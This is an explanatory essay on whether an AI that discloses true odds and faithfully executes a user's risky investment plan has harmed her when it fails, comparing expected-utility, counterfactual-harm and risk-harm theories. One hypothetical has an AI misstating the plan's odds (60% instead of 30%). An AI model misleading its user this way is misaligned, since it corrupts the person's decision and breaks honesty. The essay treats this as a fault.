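# Judging harm before or after the result when an AI faithfully carries out a risky choice

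## What does it mean to judge a risky choice before or after its result?

A risky choice is one between options whose results the chooser cannot know in advance. People can judge such a choice ex ante, by the odds and information available when it was made, or ex post, by the outcome that occurred. Economists, moral philosophers and lawyers all use this distinction, and it now matters for artificial intelligence because people have begun to give AI systems plans to carry out that may fail. Suppose an AI tells a person the true odds of a plan and carries it out exactly as ordered, but the plan fails. It isn't obvious whether the AI has made that person worse off, or whether anybody did anything wrong.

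### One plan, two verdicts

Ana has $100,000. Her AI describes a plan with a 60% chance of leaving her with $250,000 and a 40% chance of leaving her with $20,000. She understands the odds and tells the AI to carry it out. The AI does so without error, and she ends up with $20,000.

Ana is the principal: the person for whom the AI acts and who chooses the plan. What she chose is a prospect, meaning the set of possible outcomes, each with its probability. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the usual notation, which for Ana's plan gives (0.6, $250,000; 0.4, $20,000). Keeping her money is also a prospect, a trivial one: (1, $100,000). To get the expected value of the plan, multiply each outcome by its probability and add:

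0.6 × $250,000 + 0.4 × $20,000 = $150,000 + $8,000 = $158,000

So at the moment of choice, Ana gained $58,000 in expectation. A 60% chance of gaining $150,000 adds $90,000, and a 40% chance of losing $80,000 subtracts $32,000. She ran the plan once and lost $80,000. Neither outcome would have left her with $158,000, which is roughly the average she would end up with if she could run the plan many times, starting from $100,000 each time.

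Expected dollars are only the simplest way to rank prospects. The standard theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, puts a utility U (a measure of how much an outcome matters to the person) in place of the money:

U(prospect) = p₁U(x₁) + … + pₖU(xₖ)

Here the x's are the outcomes and the p's are their probabilities. Mongin and Pivato explain that if someone's preferences between prospects satisfy certain axioms, there is a function U such that the person always prefers the prospect with the higher total. The $58,000 gain assumes that every dollar matters equally to Ana. If losing $80,000 mattered to her more than one and a half times as much as gaining $150,000, keeping her money would have the higher total. For now, we will assume that the plan suited her.

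### What "before" and "after" leave open

Mongin and Pivato define ex ante and ex post as before and after the uncertainty resolves. An ex ante judgment assesses the prospect, which for Ana was better than what she had, while an ex post judgment assesses the outcome, which for her was worse. One can believe both without contradiction. The difficulty arises when someone wants a single verdict on "what the AI did for Ana" and has to choose whether to judge the prospect or the outcome.

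An ex ante judgment also needs somebody's probabilities. Economists reserve the word "risk" for cases like roulette, where the game fixes the probabilities and everyone uses the same ones. They say "uncertainty" for cases like a horse race, where each bettor has to make a personal estimate. Ana's case is like roulette because we assume the 60% is correct. Most real business plans are closer to the horse race, so even before there is a result, two careful people can disagree about whether the same plan is a good bet.

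Ex post judgments also depend on when they are made. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, imagines that an AI system had invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. People at the time might reasonably have called this aligned behaviour. If Transformers later contributed to severe harm, a test based purely on eventual consequences would classify the same act as misaligned, but the test doesn't specify how many years to wait before applying it. For Ana, the natural date is the day the plan closes and the money reaches her account, though choosing that date is only a convention.

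In Ana's case, "ex post" means looking at the outcome that came about. Welfare economists use the term differently. They apply their "ex post criterion" for social policy before the event, ranking prospects by considering people's preferences over each possible final outcome and then weighting those outcomes by probability.

### Four places where a plan can fail

Ana's AI told the principal the odds, then carried out the plan as chosen, without error or concealment. This can be called faithful execution, and it doesn't depend on whether the plan makes or loses money.

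When a plan like hers ends badly, the fault may lie in the principal's choice. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that a principal's intentions can be irrational or misinformed, so an AI that acts on them may cause bad results. If Ana had needed $90,000 for an operation the following month, ordering this plan would have been foolish even if the AI had carried it out flawlessly.

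Another is the AI's account of the odds. The plan's expected value is above $100,000 when its chance of success is above about 35%. Suppose the AI told Ana the chance was 60% when it was really 30%. The expected value would then be $89,000, so she would have accepted an expected loss of $11,000 while believing it was an expected gain of $58,000.

Execution can also go wrong. The AI might place an order twice or miss a deadline, and Ana would then face a different prospect from the one she chose.

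The remaining factor is luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* lists four kinds that the philosopher Thomas Nagel distinguished. The relevant one here is resultant luck, or luck in how things turn out once someone has acted. Only luck went wrong in Ana's case. Her choice suited her, the 60% estimate was accurate, and the orders went through, but the outcome with a 40% chance happened.

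What counts as luck depends on what the AI could have known. A much better forecaster might have foreseen the failure that Ana's AI could only treat as chance. The example avoids this problem by stipulating that 60% was the best estimate anyone could have given. With a real plan, people would first argue about whether a better estimate was possible.

A bank statement showing $20,000 looks the same in all four cases. Großmann argues more generally that a harmful outcome can't by itself establish that a system was misaligned, since an aligned system may cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. He adds that "intention" can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome the user would have endorsed, so someone who waits for the result before deciding which of these counted can describe nearly any bad result as unintended.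 He proposes fixing the target in advance. That is easy in Ana's case, because she ordered this plan at these odds, but harder when an AI has a vague brief to "grow my savings". Even with a fixed target, finding out which of the four things went wrong in a given case requires a record of what the AI told her and what it then did.

Safety researchers have their own lists of how AI causes harm, and a lost gamble fits them awkwardly. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, name four areas of risk:

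- misuse, where a user directs the AI to cause harm
- misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent
- mistakes, where it causes harm without realising it
- structural risks, which arise from many parties interacting and which no single change in behaviour would have prevented

Of the risks that Shah and colleagues list, mistakes come closest to Ana's case. Her AI did not know that its actions would lose her money, but it knew the correct probability that they would and had told her. In their example of a mistake, an AI running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Better information would have saved the line, but by stipulation no better information was available about Ana's plan. This difference doesn't count against the list, because Shah and colleagues say it isn't exhaustive, group risks by the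 remedy each one needs, and have in mind harms far larger than the loss of one person's savings.

### Wise, worse off, at fault

Someone who hears Ana's story and says "that went badly" may mean that her choice was unwise, that she is worse off, or that someone is at fault.

The settled view among decision analysts is that nobody can rate a decision by the quality of its outcome. Stanford Engineering's *Stanford professor Ron Howard shares honors pioneering decision analysis* attributes this view to Ronald Howard, a founder of the field. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) makes the same point, using the poker term "resulting" for condemning a sound play because it lost the hand. The guide describes the correct play as the one with the highest probability of winning, even if that is only 51%. This is too crude as a general rule because it leaves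 out the stakes. A 51% chance of winning a dollar against a 49% chance of losing a house is a terrible bet. The poker argument also relies on repetition. A player who keeps making good plays comes out ahead over many hands, but Ana chose only once, so she couldn't count on later wins to make up for a loss. The case for calling her choice wise therefore has to rest on the possible results, their probabilities, and what she cared about.

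The guide's fuller account of a good decision suits Ana better. On that account, a good decision fits the facts and the decision-maker's values, is practical, and can adapt to new information. She could have checked all four before the plan began.

Whether she is worse off is a separate question, and answering it requires a baseline to compare her outcome with. She has $80,000 less than she started with, and $80,000 less than she would have had if she had refused. Theories of harm differ on whether this comparison matters when the person accepted the gamble.

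Fault also requires an act or omission that someone can fairly criticise. A loss is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. If the plan had succeeded in the earlier case, where the AI said 60% when the truth was 30%, Ana would be $150,000 richer and her choice would have been reasonable given what she had heard. But her AI would still have misled her about the largest financial decision of her life. The reasonableness of her choice, its result and the AI's fault are separate questions, and inferring the answer to one from the answer to another leads to the wrong judgment in both versions of the case.

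### Two senses of intent alignment

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that "alignment" has many definitions, not all of them compatible, and that much current research uses "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one common conception, in which an AI is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Ana's AI meets both definitions, at least if she intended it to run the plan. A narrower term, intent alignment, is more useful here, and it has two senses.

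The older definition comes from Paul Christiano, who later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), he calls an AI A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He means it to describe the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability. If A goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A is still aligned because it was acting on its best guess about what H wanted. Speaking to Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast in 2021, Christiano kept the definition, admitted that it isn't crisp, and added that the AI need not understand everything a person desires.

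Christiano says that aligned does not mean perfect. An aligned assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, fail to see that the person it is helping would mind a side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Joseph Carlsmith gives a financial example in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), in which an AI tries to make money on the stock market for its designer and fails because it was wrong about which way a price would move. He classes this behaviour as unintended but not misaligned, because the problem was the AI's competence and not its objective. All of these failures involve errors. Ana's AI made no error, so her case adds a way for an aligned AI to fail that is not on Christiano's list.

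Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, gave "intent alignment" a different meaning in a set of linked definitions in 2020. An AI is impact aligned if it does not take actions that people would judge to be bad, whether problematic or catastrophic. Its behavioural objective is the goal it appears to be pursuing, judging by what it does. It is intent aligned if the best possible pursuit of that objective would be impact aligned, and capability robust if it pursues the objective well even in conditions unlike its training.

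Christiano's test asks what the AI is trying to do for a particular person. Hubinger's asks how the AI would behave if it pursued its apparent goal without ever making a mistake, and whether people would object to that behaviour. An AI that loyally helps a thief to steal is aligned with the thief on Christiano's definition and fails Hubinger's. A program that plays harmless chess and has no notion of what anyone wants could pass Hubinger's and fail Christiano's. (Below, "intent alignment" alone means Christiano's sense.)

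It is not entirely clear how perfect the imagined pursuit has to be. Carlsmith notes that the idea resembles Eliezer Yudkowsky's test of whether an AI would stay safe if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome directly. Carlsmith doubts that "arbitrarily capable" has a definite meaning. This matters for Ana, because an AI that merely made no mistakes would still have offered her a 40% chance of losing $80,000, while an AI with the powers in Yudkowsky's test would never have done so.

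Hubinger's definitions support the claim that an AI will be impact aligned if it is intent aligned in his sense and also capability robust. Loosely, good intent plus enough competence gives good behaviour. Ana's case seems to challenge this claim because her AI had an unobjectionable aim and pursued it without error, yet its action cost her $80,000, which many people would call a bad thing for an AI to do to its user. Whether the claim holds depends on whether people should judge the action before or after the result is known, which the definition of impact alignment doesn't specify.

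## When a good gamble fails, has the person been harmed?

The most widely accepted theory of harm, the counterfactual comparative account, holds that an action harms someone overall if and only if she would have been better off without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) used this account to build what they describe as the first formal definition of harm. Its critics include the philosopher Ben Bradley, quoted in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), who thinks the account faces counterexamples "that seem fatal" and would rather replace the notion of harm than repair it.

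Ana ended up with $20,000. If the AI had refused to carry out the plan and she had kept her money, she would have $100,000, so the AI's action seems at first to have harmed her by $80,000. The favourable odds and her consent don't reduce this figure, because the account only compares how well off she is with how well off she would have been.

But suppose Ana had already made up her mind. If the AI had refused, she would have opened a brokerage account, placed the same trades herself and ended up with the same $20,000. In that case the AI's action made no difference to her, so it did not harm her. Her understanding of the odds, the AI's conduct and her final bank balance are the same in both stories, so the verdict changes only because the baseline is different.

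### Which baseline?

Part of the problem is that the AI both described the plan to Ana and carried it out. If she would never have thought of the plan herself, she would still have $100,000 had the AI not described it. But if she would have gone ahead with or without help once she had heard of it, she would have lost the money even if the AI had refused to trade. On the comparative account, the AI's accurate description then harmed her by $80,000 and its trading did not harm her at all, although most people would attribute the harm to the trading.

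Some AI researchers judge harm by comparison with what the person would have done unaided. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) examines software that gives an expert a short list of options and requires the expert to choose from it. The paper counts a harm whenever an expert who would have been right alone would have been wrong with the software. Using predictions from two studies with human participants, it finds a trade-off between making such systems accurate and avoiding harm, so a tool that helps on average can still lead the expert to get some answers wrong that they would have got right alone. By this standard, Ana's AI harmed her only if she would have done better without it.

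Many people will resist the idea that the AI did no harm just because Ana had a fallback. Philosophers call this problem preemption. In an example that Richens and colleagues discuss, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs moments before a second thief would have stolen them. Bob is no worse off than he would have been, yet Alice surely harmed him. Ana's case has the same causal structure, but a harm of zero seems easier to accept there because her fallback was her own free decision, whereas the second thief would also have wronged Bob.

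Comparing Ana with how she was before avoids the question of what she would have done without the AI. *What it means for an event to harm* proposes a historical baseline of this general kind as an alternative to the counterfactual one. Ana had $100,000 and now has $20,000, so she is down $80,000. But a simple before-and-after comparison fails when things were already getting worse. If her bank had been about to collapse and the AI had rescued $20,000 of her savings, she would also be down $80,000, and it would be strange to call the rescue a harm.

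Richens and colleagues hold that whoever asks whether an action caused harm has to supply the baseline. They compare this to asking whether a treatment is effective, which has no answer until someone says whether the alternative is a placebo or another drug. When a patient dies after a treatment, the natural comparison is with no treatment. When a doctor neglects to give the standard treatment, it is with giving that treatment. When a passer-by with no duty of care does nothing, the comparison is with doing nothing, so the passer-by failed to help but did no harm.

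We can measure what the plan cost Ana against a baseline of keeping the money, or what using the AI cost her against a baseline of trading by herself. If the baseline were "do what the principal ordered", faithful execution could never count as harming anyone, because the AI's action would always match the baseline. A company selling the AI would have an obvious reason to prefer that one. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risks of AI agents' actions, addresses this by writing the default action into the contract in advance, so that the operator can't choose a convenient one later. The parties still have to agree on a baseline when they sign.

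### Expected harm and expected benefit

So far harm has been something we measure after the result. Richens and colleagues also define it before the result, which lets an agent take it into account when it decides. Suppose an agent takes action a, which leads to outcome y, when the default action might have led to some other outcome y*. Leaving out the background conditions that their full definition includes, the harm is

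h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

U is the person's utility, and P(y* | a, y) is the probability that the default would have produced y*, given what actually happened. The "max" means that only cases where the default would have been better count as harm. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. The expected harm of an action, before it is taken, is the average of h over its possible outcomes.

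Their first theorem links this to ordinary expected utility:

expected benefit − expected harm = expected utility of the action − expected utility of the default

In any case, the person either gains or loses relative to the default, so benefit minus harm equals the utility of the outcome minus the utility of the default. Averaging over all cases proves the theorem.

For example, if utility equals money and the default is that Ana keeps her $100,000, her plan's expected gain of $58,000 is an expected benefit of $90,000 minus an expected harm of $32,000. So even judged ex ante, the plan does carry an expected harm, but the larger expected benefit outweighs it.

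Richens and colleagues defend splitting the $58,000 into two parts with a medical example. A disease kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so anyone looking only at survival statistics would be indifferent between them. They say that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1, but cite no survey of doctors.

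The two treatments differ in which patients die. In the model, half of patients are robust enough to survive the disease untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2, with each trait independent of the others. The only patients who die under Treatment 1 are those who are resistant and not robust. They would have died anyway, so its expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 kills everyone with the allergy, half of whom would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, and Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1, so both raise the survival rate from 50% to 80% and the theorem still holds.

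Ana's plan is like Treatment 2. A plan with about a 39% chance of $250,000 and otherwise no change to her savings would have the same expected gain but no expected harm. Many people would choose that plan, and the expected gain can't explain why, because it is the same for both.

An agent that cares about this difference is harm-averse in the sense of Richens and colleagues. It maximises U − λh, where λ is the extra weight on harm. At λ = 0 it maximises expected utility. At λ = 1 it requires two units of expected benefit for each unit of expected harm. Ana's plan is worth $158,000 − λ × $32,000 and keeping her money is worth $100,000, so the two are equal when λ is about 1.81, and a harm-averse AI with a higher λ would decline her plan.

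The AI's decision also depends on the default against which harm is measured. If the default is that Ana keeps her money, an AI with λ = 2 refuses, because the plan scores $94,000 and refusing scores $100,000. But the default might be that the plan goes ahead, as it might for an AI whose job is to follow instructions. Carrying out the plan then causes no harm by definition. Assuming that refusing would leave Ana with her $100,000, it has an expected harm of $90,000, because there is a 60% chance that it deprives her of $150,000. The same AI now goes ahead, with λ and the odds unchanged, so "first, do no harm" gives little guidance until someone has fixed the default.

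An agent that can adjust its action gradually can sometimes avoid much of the expected harm while giving up little benefit. Richens and colleagues tested their method on a published model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a zero dose as the default. Compared with the dose that maximised the average improvement, a somewhat lower dose cut expected harm by 90% and gave up only 2% of the improvement. Ana can't improve her trade-off by putting in less money. If she put in half her savings, her expected harm and expected benefit would both halve, so the break-even λ would still be 1.81.

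### The assistant paradox

Richens and colleagues use an investment to show how harm aversion differs from ordinary risk aversion. Alice invests $80 and expects a return that follows a bell curve with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. She asks an AI to manage the investment. It can multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

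They then compare three AIs:

- The first maximises expected return, so it multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.
- The second subtracts a penalty for variance, a standard way to model risk aversion. It never makes the clever trade, however large or small the penalty. Once the penalty is large enough it cancels the investment.
- The third subtracts a penalty for harm. It multiplies the investment by 20 when λ is below about 11.9 and makes the clever trade when λ is higher. It never reduces or cancels the investment.

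The paradox is that the second AI would cancel Alice's investment rather than take the extra $10, which is certain and can't make her worse off. Its penalty on variance applies even to market swings the AI didn't cause, and the clever trade leaves all of those swings in place. The third AI counts only losses that Alice would not have had under the default, so it doesn't penalize the extra $10.

This is a good argument against using variance as a stand-in for harm, but it is less reassuring about harm aversion. An AI with λ = 2 is cautious enough to refuse Ana's plan, yet it would multiply Alice's investment by 20, partly because Alice pays nothing for the larger stake in this example. If she had to repay $80 for every extra multiple, the average gain from multiplying would be much smaller, and the third AI would switch to the clever trade at a λ of about 0.63, not 11.9. So the high threshold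 comes from generous assumptions about the investment, and we can infer little from it about harm aversion in general.

Richens and colleagues also prove a broader theorem, which covers any objective that depends only on the action, the circumstances and the outcome, and not on what would have happened otherwise. Under mild assumptions about the user's preferences, for each such objective there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes after which an agent with that objective may choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains in the new conditions. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely.

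### A default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues agree that harm involves a comparison, but they replace the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. On their definition, an action harms someone if it causes her an outcome below that level and some alternative action would have caused a better one.

The answer depends heavily on what "caused" means. The comparative account's test is whether the outcome would have been different without the action. Beckers and colleagues use a more permissive test, which lets them hold some facts at their actual values while imagining the alternative. This is how they deal with preemption. In the version of Ana's story where she would have traded for herself, she didn't actually trade, because the AI did it first. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that the AI refuses, Ana keeps her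 $100,000. If the default level is what she had at the start, the AI therefore harmed her.

*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), a companion paper, measures the size of the harm by subtracting the actual utility from the default utility or the utility of the better alternative, whichever is lower. If utility equals money, the harm is $100,000 − $20,000 = $80,000, whether Ana would otherwise have kept her money or placed the trades herself. The plain comparative account gives $80,000 in the first case and nothing in the second.

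The extended definition from Richens and colleagues can also give $80,000 in the second case. It allows the user to ignore some of the routes by which an action affects a person, and here the user would ignore the effect of the AI's refusal on Ana's own decision to trade. Beckers and colleagues fairly object that this lets people tailor the answer, since nothing in the definition tells them which routes to ignore. But the permissive test has its own problem, which Richens and colleagues illustrate with a drowning soldier. One sniper will shoot him if his officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sniper kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the definition of Beckers and colleagues implies that the officer harmed him by staying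 put, even though he was going to die either way. Anyone who relies on this test to say that the AI harmed Ana despite her fallback has to explain why the officer is different.

The default utility is also open to dispute, and Beckers and colleagues don't say how to choose it. In their example, a customer who doesn't tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in much of Europe. One could argue that Ana was entitled to expect the $100,000 she already had, or that after she chose the plan, she was entitled only to have the gamble carried out fairly, including its 40% chance of $20,000. If the default is $20,000, her outcome is not below it and nobody harmed her. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength because it shows exactly what people disagree about, but it also means that the definition can't settle Ana's case.

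The choice of default can also decide what an AI ought to do. *Quantifying Harm* includes a case in which medication keeps a patient stable but not fully well, while surgery offers a complete cure with a small risk of death. If the default is full health, surgery has the lower expected harm. If the patient has got used to the medication and the default is her present state, medication has the lower expected harm. The same is true of Ana's plan. With a default of $100,000, the plan has an expected harm of $32,000 and keeping her money has none. With a default of $250,000, keeping her money has an expected harm of $90,000, while the plan's is still $32,000. An AI that only tried to minimise expected harm would refuse the plan under the first default and carry it out under the second. Under the $100,000 default, it would refuse every gamble with any chance of loss, however good the odds, which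 is far too cautious for most people.

Even when people agree on the default, they may disagree about which alternatives were available. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a worse crash and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured Bob more. Bob says the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. Similarly, Ana might argue that the AI should have offered her the same plan with insurance against the worst outcome. That is a complaint about harm only if such insurance was available.

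The two groups also disagree about the medical treatments. Beckers and colleagues find that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%, where Richens and colleagues had 0% and 10%. The 16% are patients who died under Treatment 1 but would have recovered under Treatment 2. Richens and colleagues reply that Treatment 1 merely failed to help these patients, and that a medicine's harms are usually described by comparing it with a placebo. Beckers and colleagues answer that if "no treatment" is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, so doing nothing would rank above Treatment 2. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the agent in *Counterfactual harm* weighs harm against utility and would prefer no treatment to Treatment 2 only if λ were above 3.

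### Doing without counterfactuals

All of these definitions depend on what would have happened otherwise, which usually nobody can observe. Suppose again that Ana would have traded for herself at the same odds, but a few minutes later than the AI did, and that the AI's trades failed. If the two attempts always succeed or fail together, the harm is zero. If they are independent, she had a 60% chance of ending with $250,000, and the formula gives a harm of 0.6 × $230,000 = $138,000. If hers would always have succeeded when the AI's failed, the harm is $230,000. Nobody could determine which case holds from records of how often such trades succeed. The problem disappears when the baseline is keeping her money, because that outcome is certain.

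Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, give this as one reason to prefer what they call an interventionist definition, under which an action is harmful compared with a baseline if its expected utility is lower. Ana's plan was not harmful in this sense, since it raised the expected value of her position by $58,000. Losing the money doesn't change that, because the definition doesn't take the actual result into account.

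Their other reason is that counterfactual comparisons can go round in a circle. They imagine three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis:

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 cured with side effects, 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 cured without side effects, 5/6 develop multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis |

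At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who tried to minimise the proportion of patients made worse off by each change could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which are worse than no treatment by the same test.

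This is a serious problem for a rule that judges an action by the proportion of people it harms. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this proportion the harm rate and notes that even an action that is better on average can have a high one if its results vary enough. Ana's plan has a harm rate of 40% compared with keeping her money. But the argument doesn't apply to the main proposal in *Counterfactual harm*. The circle appears when the baseline changes with each comparison. Once the default is fixed, U − λh gives every option a single expected score, and ranking options by a score can't produce a circle.

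Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that expected utility has a weakness too. If the six possible results for the tuberculosis patient score from 1 to 6 in order, all three options have the same expected utility, 3.5. Other scores that keep the same order can produce any ranking of the three options. So their definition avoids the argument about baselines, but people still have to agree on how bad each result is.

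### Is the risk itself a harm?

Between giving the order and learning the result, Ana faced a 40% chance of losing most of her savings. Some legal philosophers think that bearing such a risk can be a harm even if nothing bad comes of it. They call this risk-harm, to distinguish it from outcome-harm, which is the loss itself. Risk-harm is clearest when the loss never happens. Suppose someone fires a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping person, the hammer falls on an empty chamber, and the sleeper never finds out. He has no injury and no fear, but it seems wrong to say that nothing happened to him.

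Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is risk a harm?* (2003) that imposing a risk on someone harms that person, because people prefer not to bear such risks. She adds that her argument does not by itself settle whether those who impose risks should be liable or punished. John Oberdiek also defends the view that risk is a harm, but he appeals to autonomy. He argues that a risk closes off safe options that a person would otherwise have had, whether or not she knows about it.

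The main objection comes from Stephen Perry. *LEX LOCI 2013* (2013), a student law journal, summarises his argument. If the world is deterministic, someone with full information could tell from the start who would be injured and who would not. The first group suffers an outcome-harm and the second suffers nothing, so the risk itself is not a further setback to anyone. On this view, Ana's trades were going to fail from the moment she ordered them, and the 40% only reflected everyone's ignorance. Finkelstein replies that this matters only if outcome-harms are the only harms that deserve compensation. The reply shows that Perry can't assume his conclusion, but it doesn't identify what the person lost by being put at risk. For that, Finkelstein has to rely on the claim that frustrating the preference is itself a setback.

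Rowe, in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?*, gives a different argument against the idea. Oberdiek defines risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have, and Rowe argues that risks in this subjective sense do not harm. Evidence can change while everything about the endangered person stays the same, so it is hard to see how evidence alone could damage her health, for example. Defining risk by how often similar people suffer the injury makes it less subjective, but then Perry's objection applies again, because with full information we could separate those people into the ones who suffer it and the ones who don't.

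We can assess Ana's case without settling this debate, because the defenders of risk-harm mostly have other cases in mind. Placani (2016), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, defends it for risks that someone intentionally imposes on people who haven't consented, because such a risk can deny a person's moral status and so set back her interest in dignity. Zhou, in *Undesirably risky affairs*, describes the denial of risk-harm as the dominant view and defends an account on which unwanted risks can harm, but Ana wanted hers. On Oberdiek's view, her AI looks more like a benefactor, since it gave her an option she didn't have and left her free to turn it down. Rowe notes that the thesis, as its defenders put it, covers basic welfare interests such as health and freedom from coercion. Ana's savings might qualify if she needed them for an operation, but less clearly if they were spare.

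If chances do count, good chances should count as well as bad ones. If a 40% chance of losing $80,000 harmed Ana, a 60% chance of gaining $150,000 benefited her, and the benefit was larger. Counting chances therefore makes her better off while she waits for the result. It would also be a mistake to add the harm of the risk to the harm of the loss. The AI would then be responsible for $32,000 of harm for the risk and $80,000 for the loss, a total of $112,000, which is more than Ana could have lost.

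### Harmed but not wronged

The accounts give different verdicts on Ana partly because they judge her at different moments. The table takes utility as equal to money.

| Account | When it applies | Verdict on the AI's action |
|---|---|---|
| Comparative, if she would have kept her money | After the result | Harmed her by $80,000 |
| Comparative, if she would have made the same trades | After the result | No harm |
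| Expected harm and benefit (Richens and colleagues), keeping her money as default | At the choice | $32,000 harm, $90,000 benefit |
| Interventionist (Sawant and Stensrud) | At the choice | No harm |
| Default utility of $100,000 (Beckers and colleagues) | After the result | Harmed her by $80,000, even if she would have made the same trades |
| Risk as a harm (Placani, Zhou) | While she bears the risk | No harm, because she chose the risk |

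Before the result is known, she is not worse off on balance under any account in the table. Afterward, the most natural baseline is the money she had and could have kept, and by that measure she is $80,000 worse off. Telling her otherwise because the odds were good would be evasive. But if she really would have made the same trades herself, it is more accurate to say that she was harmed by the plan and not by the AI's help.

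Whether anyone wronged Ana is a different matter. Placani separates "Is a risk of harm a wrong?" from "Is a risk of harm a harm?" and links the first to whether, on the balance of reasons, one ought not to impose the risk. The answers can differ. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes a medication to a patient, who then has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. They say that the doctor clearly harmed the patient, even though prescribing the medication was morally preferable. Ana's AI is in a similar position, with the added defence that Ana knew the odds and gave the order.

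## Whose attitude to risk decides whether the gamble was a good one?

Ana's plan would turn her $100,000 into $158,000 on average, but a careful person who knew the odds could still reject it. The decision depends on the person's risk attitude, meaning how much expected gain they will give up to avoid, or to take, a spread of outcomes. Calling the plan a good choice ex ante has no fixed meaning until someone specifies that attitude.

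### Three valuations of the same plan

A simple way to compare attitudes to risk is by certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount of money that a person values as much as a given gamble. Ana should take the plan if her certainty equivalent for it is above $100,000, and keep her money if it is below.

A person who is risk-neutral about money values a gamble at its average. Her certainty equivalent is $158,000, so she accepts easily.

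Expected utility theory makes room for caution by letting each extra dollar matter less than the one before. Suppose Ana's utility is the logarithm of her wealth. Every doubling of her money then adds the same amount of utility, so going from $20,000 to $40,000 matters as much as going from $100,000 to $200,000. The plan's expected utility is

0.6 × ln(250,000) + 0.4 × ln(20,000) ≈ 11.419

The gamble has the same utility for her as a sure amount of about $91,000, so she declines it. Success would gain her about 1.3 doublings and failure would lose her about 2.3, and a 60% chance of the gain doesn't make up for a 40% chance of the loss.

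That answer assumes the $100,000 is everything she has. If she had another $20,000 in a second account, failure would leave her with $40,000 in total, and the gamble would be worth almost $126,000 to her, compared with $120,000 for doing nothing, so she would accept. An AI that knows Ana's attitude to risk but not her other savings can therefore still get the answer wrong.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a different theory, risk-weighted expected utility. It leaves the utilities alone and changes how much weight the chances get. For a gamble with two outcomes, the value is

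u(worse) + r(p)[u(better) − u(worse)]

Here p is the chance of the better outcome, and r is a risk function that turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. The person is sure of getting at least the worse outcome, so the formula starts with its utility and adds the possible gain in utility, multiplied by r(p). If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is lower than p, the person is risk-averse, because the gain gets less weight than its probability. With more than two outcomes, one ranks them from worst to best and multiplies each step up in utility by r applied to the probability of doing at least that well.

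Buchak's usual example is r(p) = p², which Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, apply to a coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100. The toss gains $50 on average, but its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −$25, so the person refuses it. For Ana's plan, with utility equal to money, the calculation is

$20,000 + 0.36 × $230,000 = $102,800

She accepts, but only just.

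| Attitude | Certainty equivalent | Decision | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | $158,000 | Accept | About 35% |
| r(p) = p², utility equal to money | $102,800 | Barely accept | About 59% |
| Logarithmic utility | About $91,000 | Decline | About 64% |

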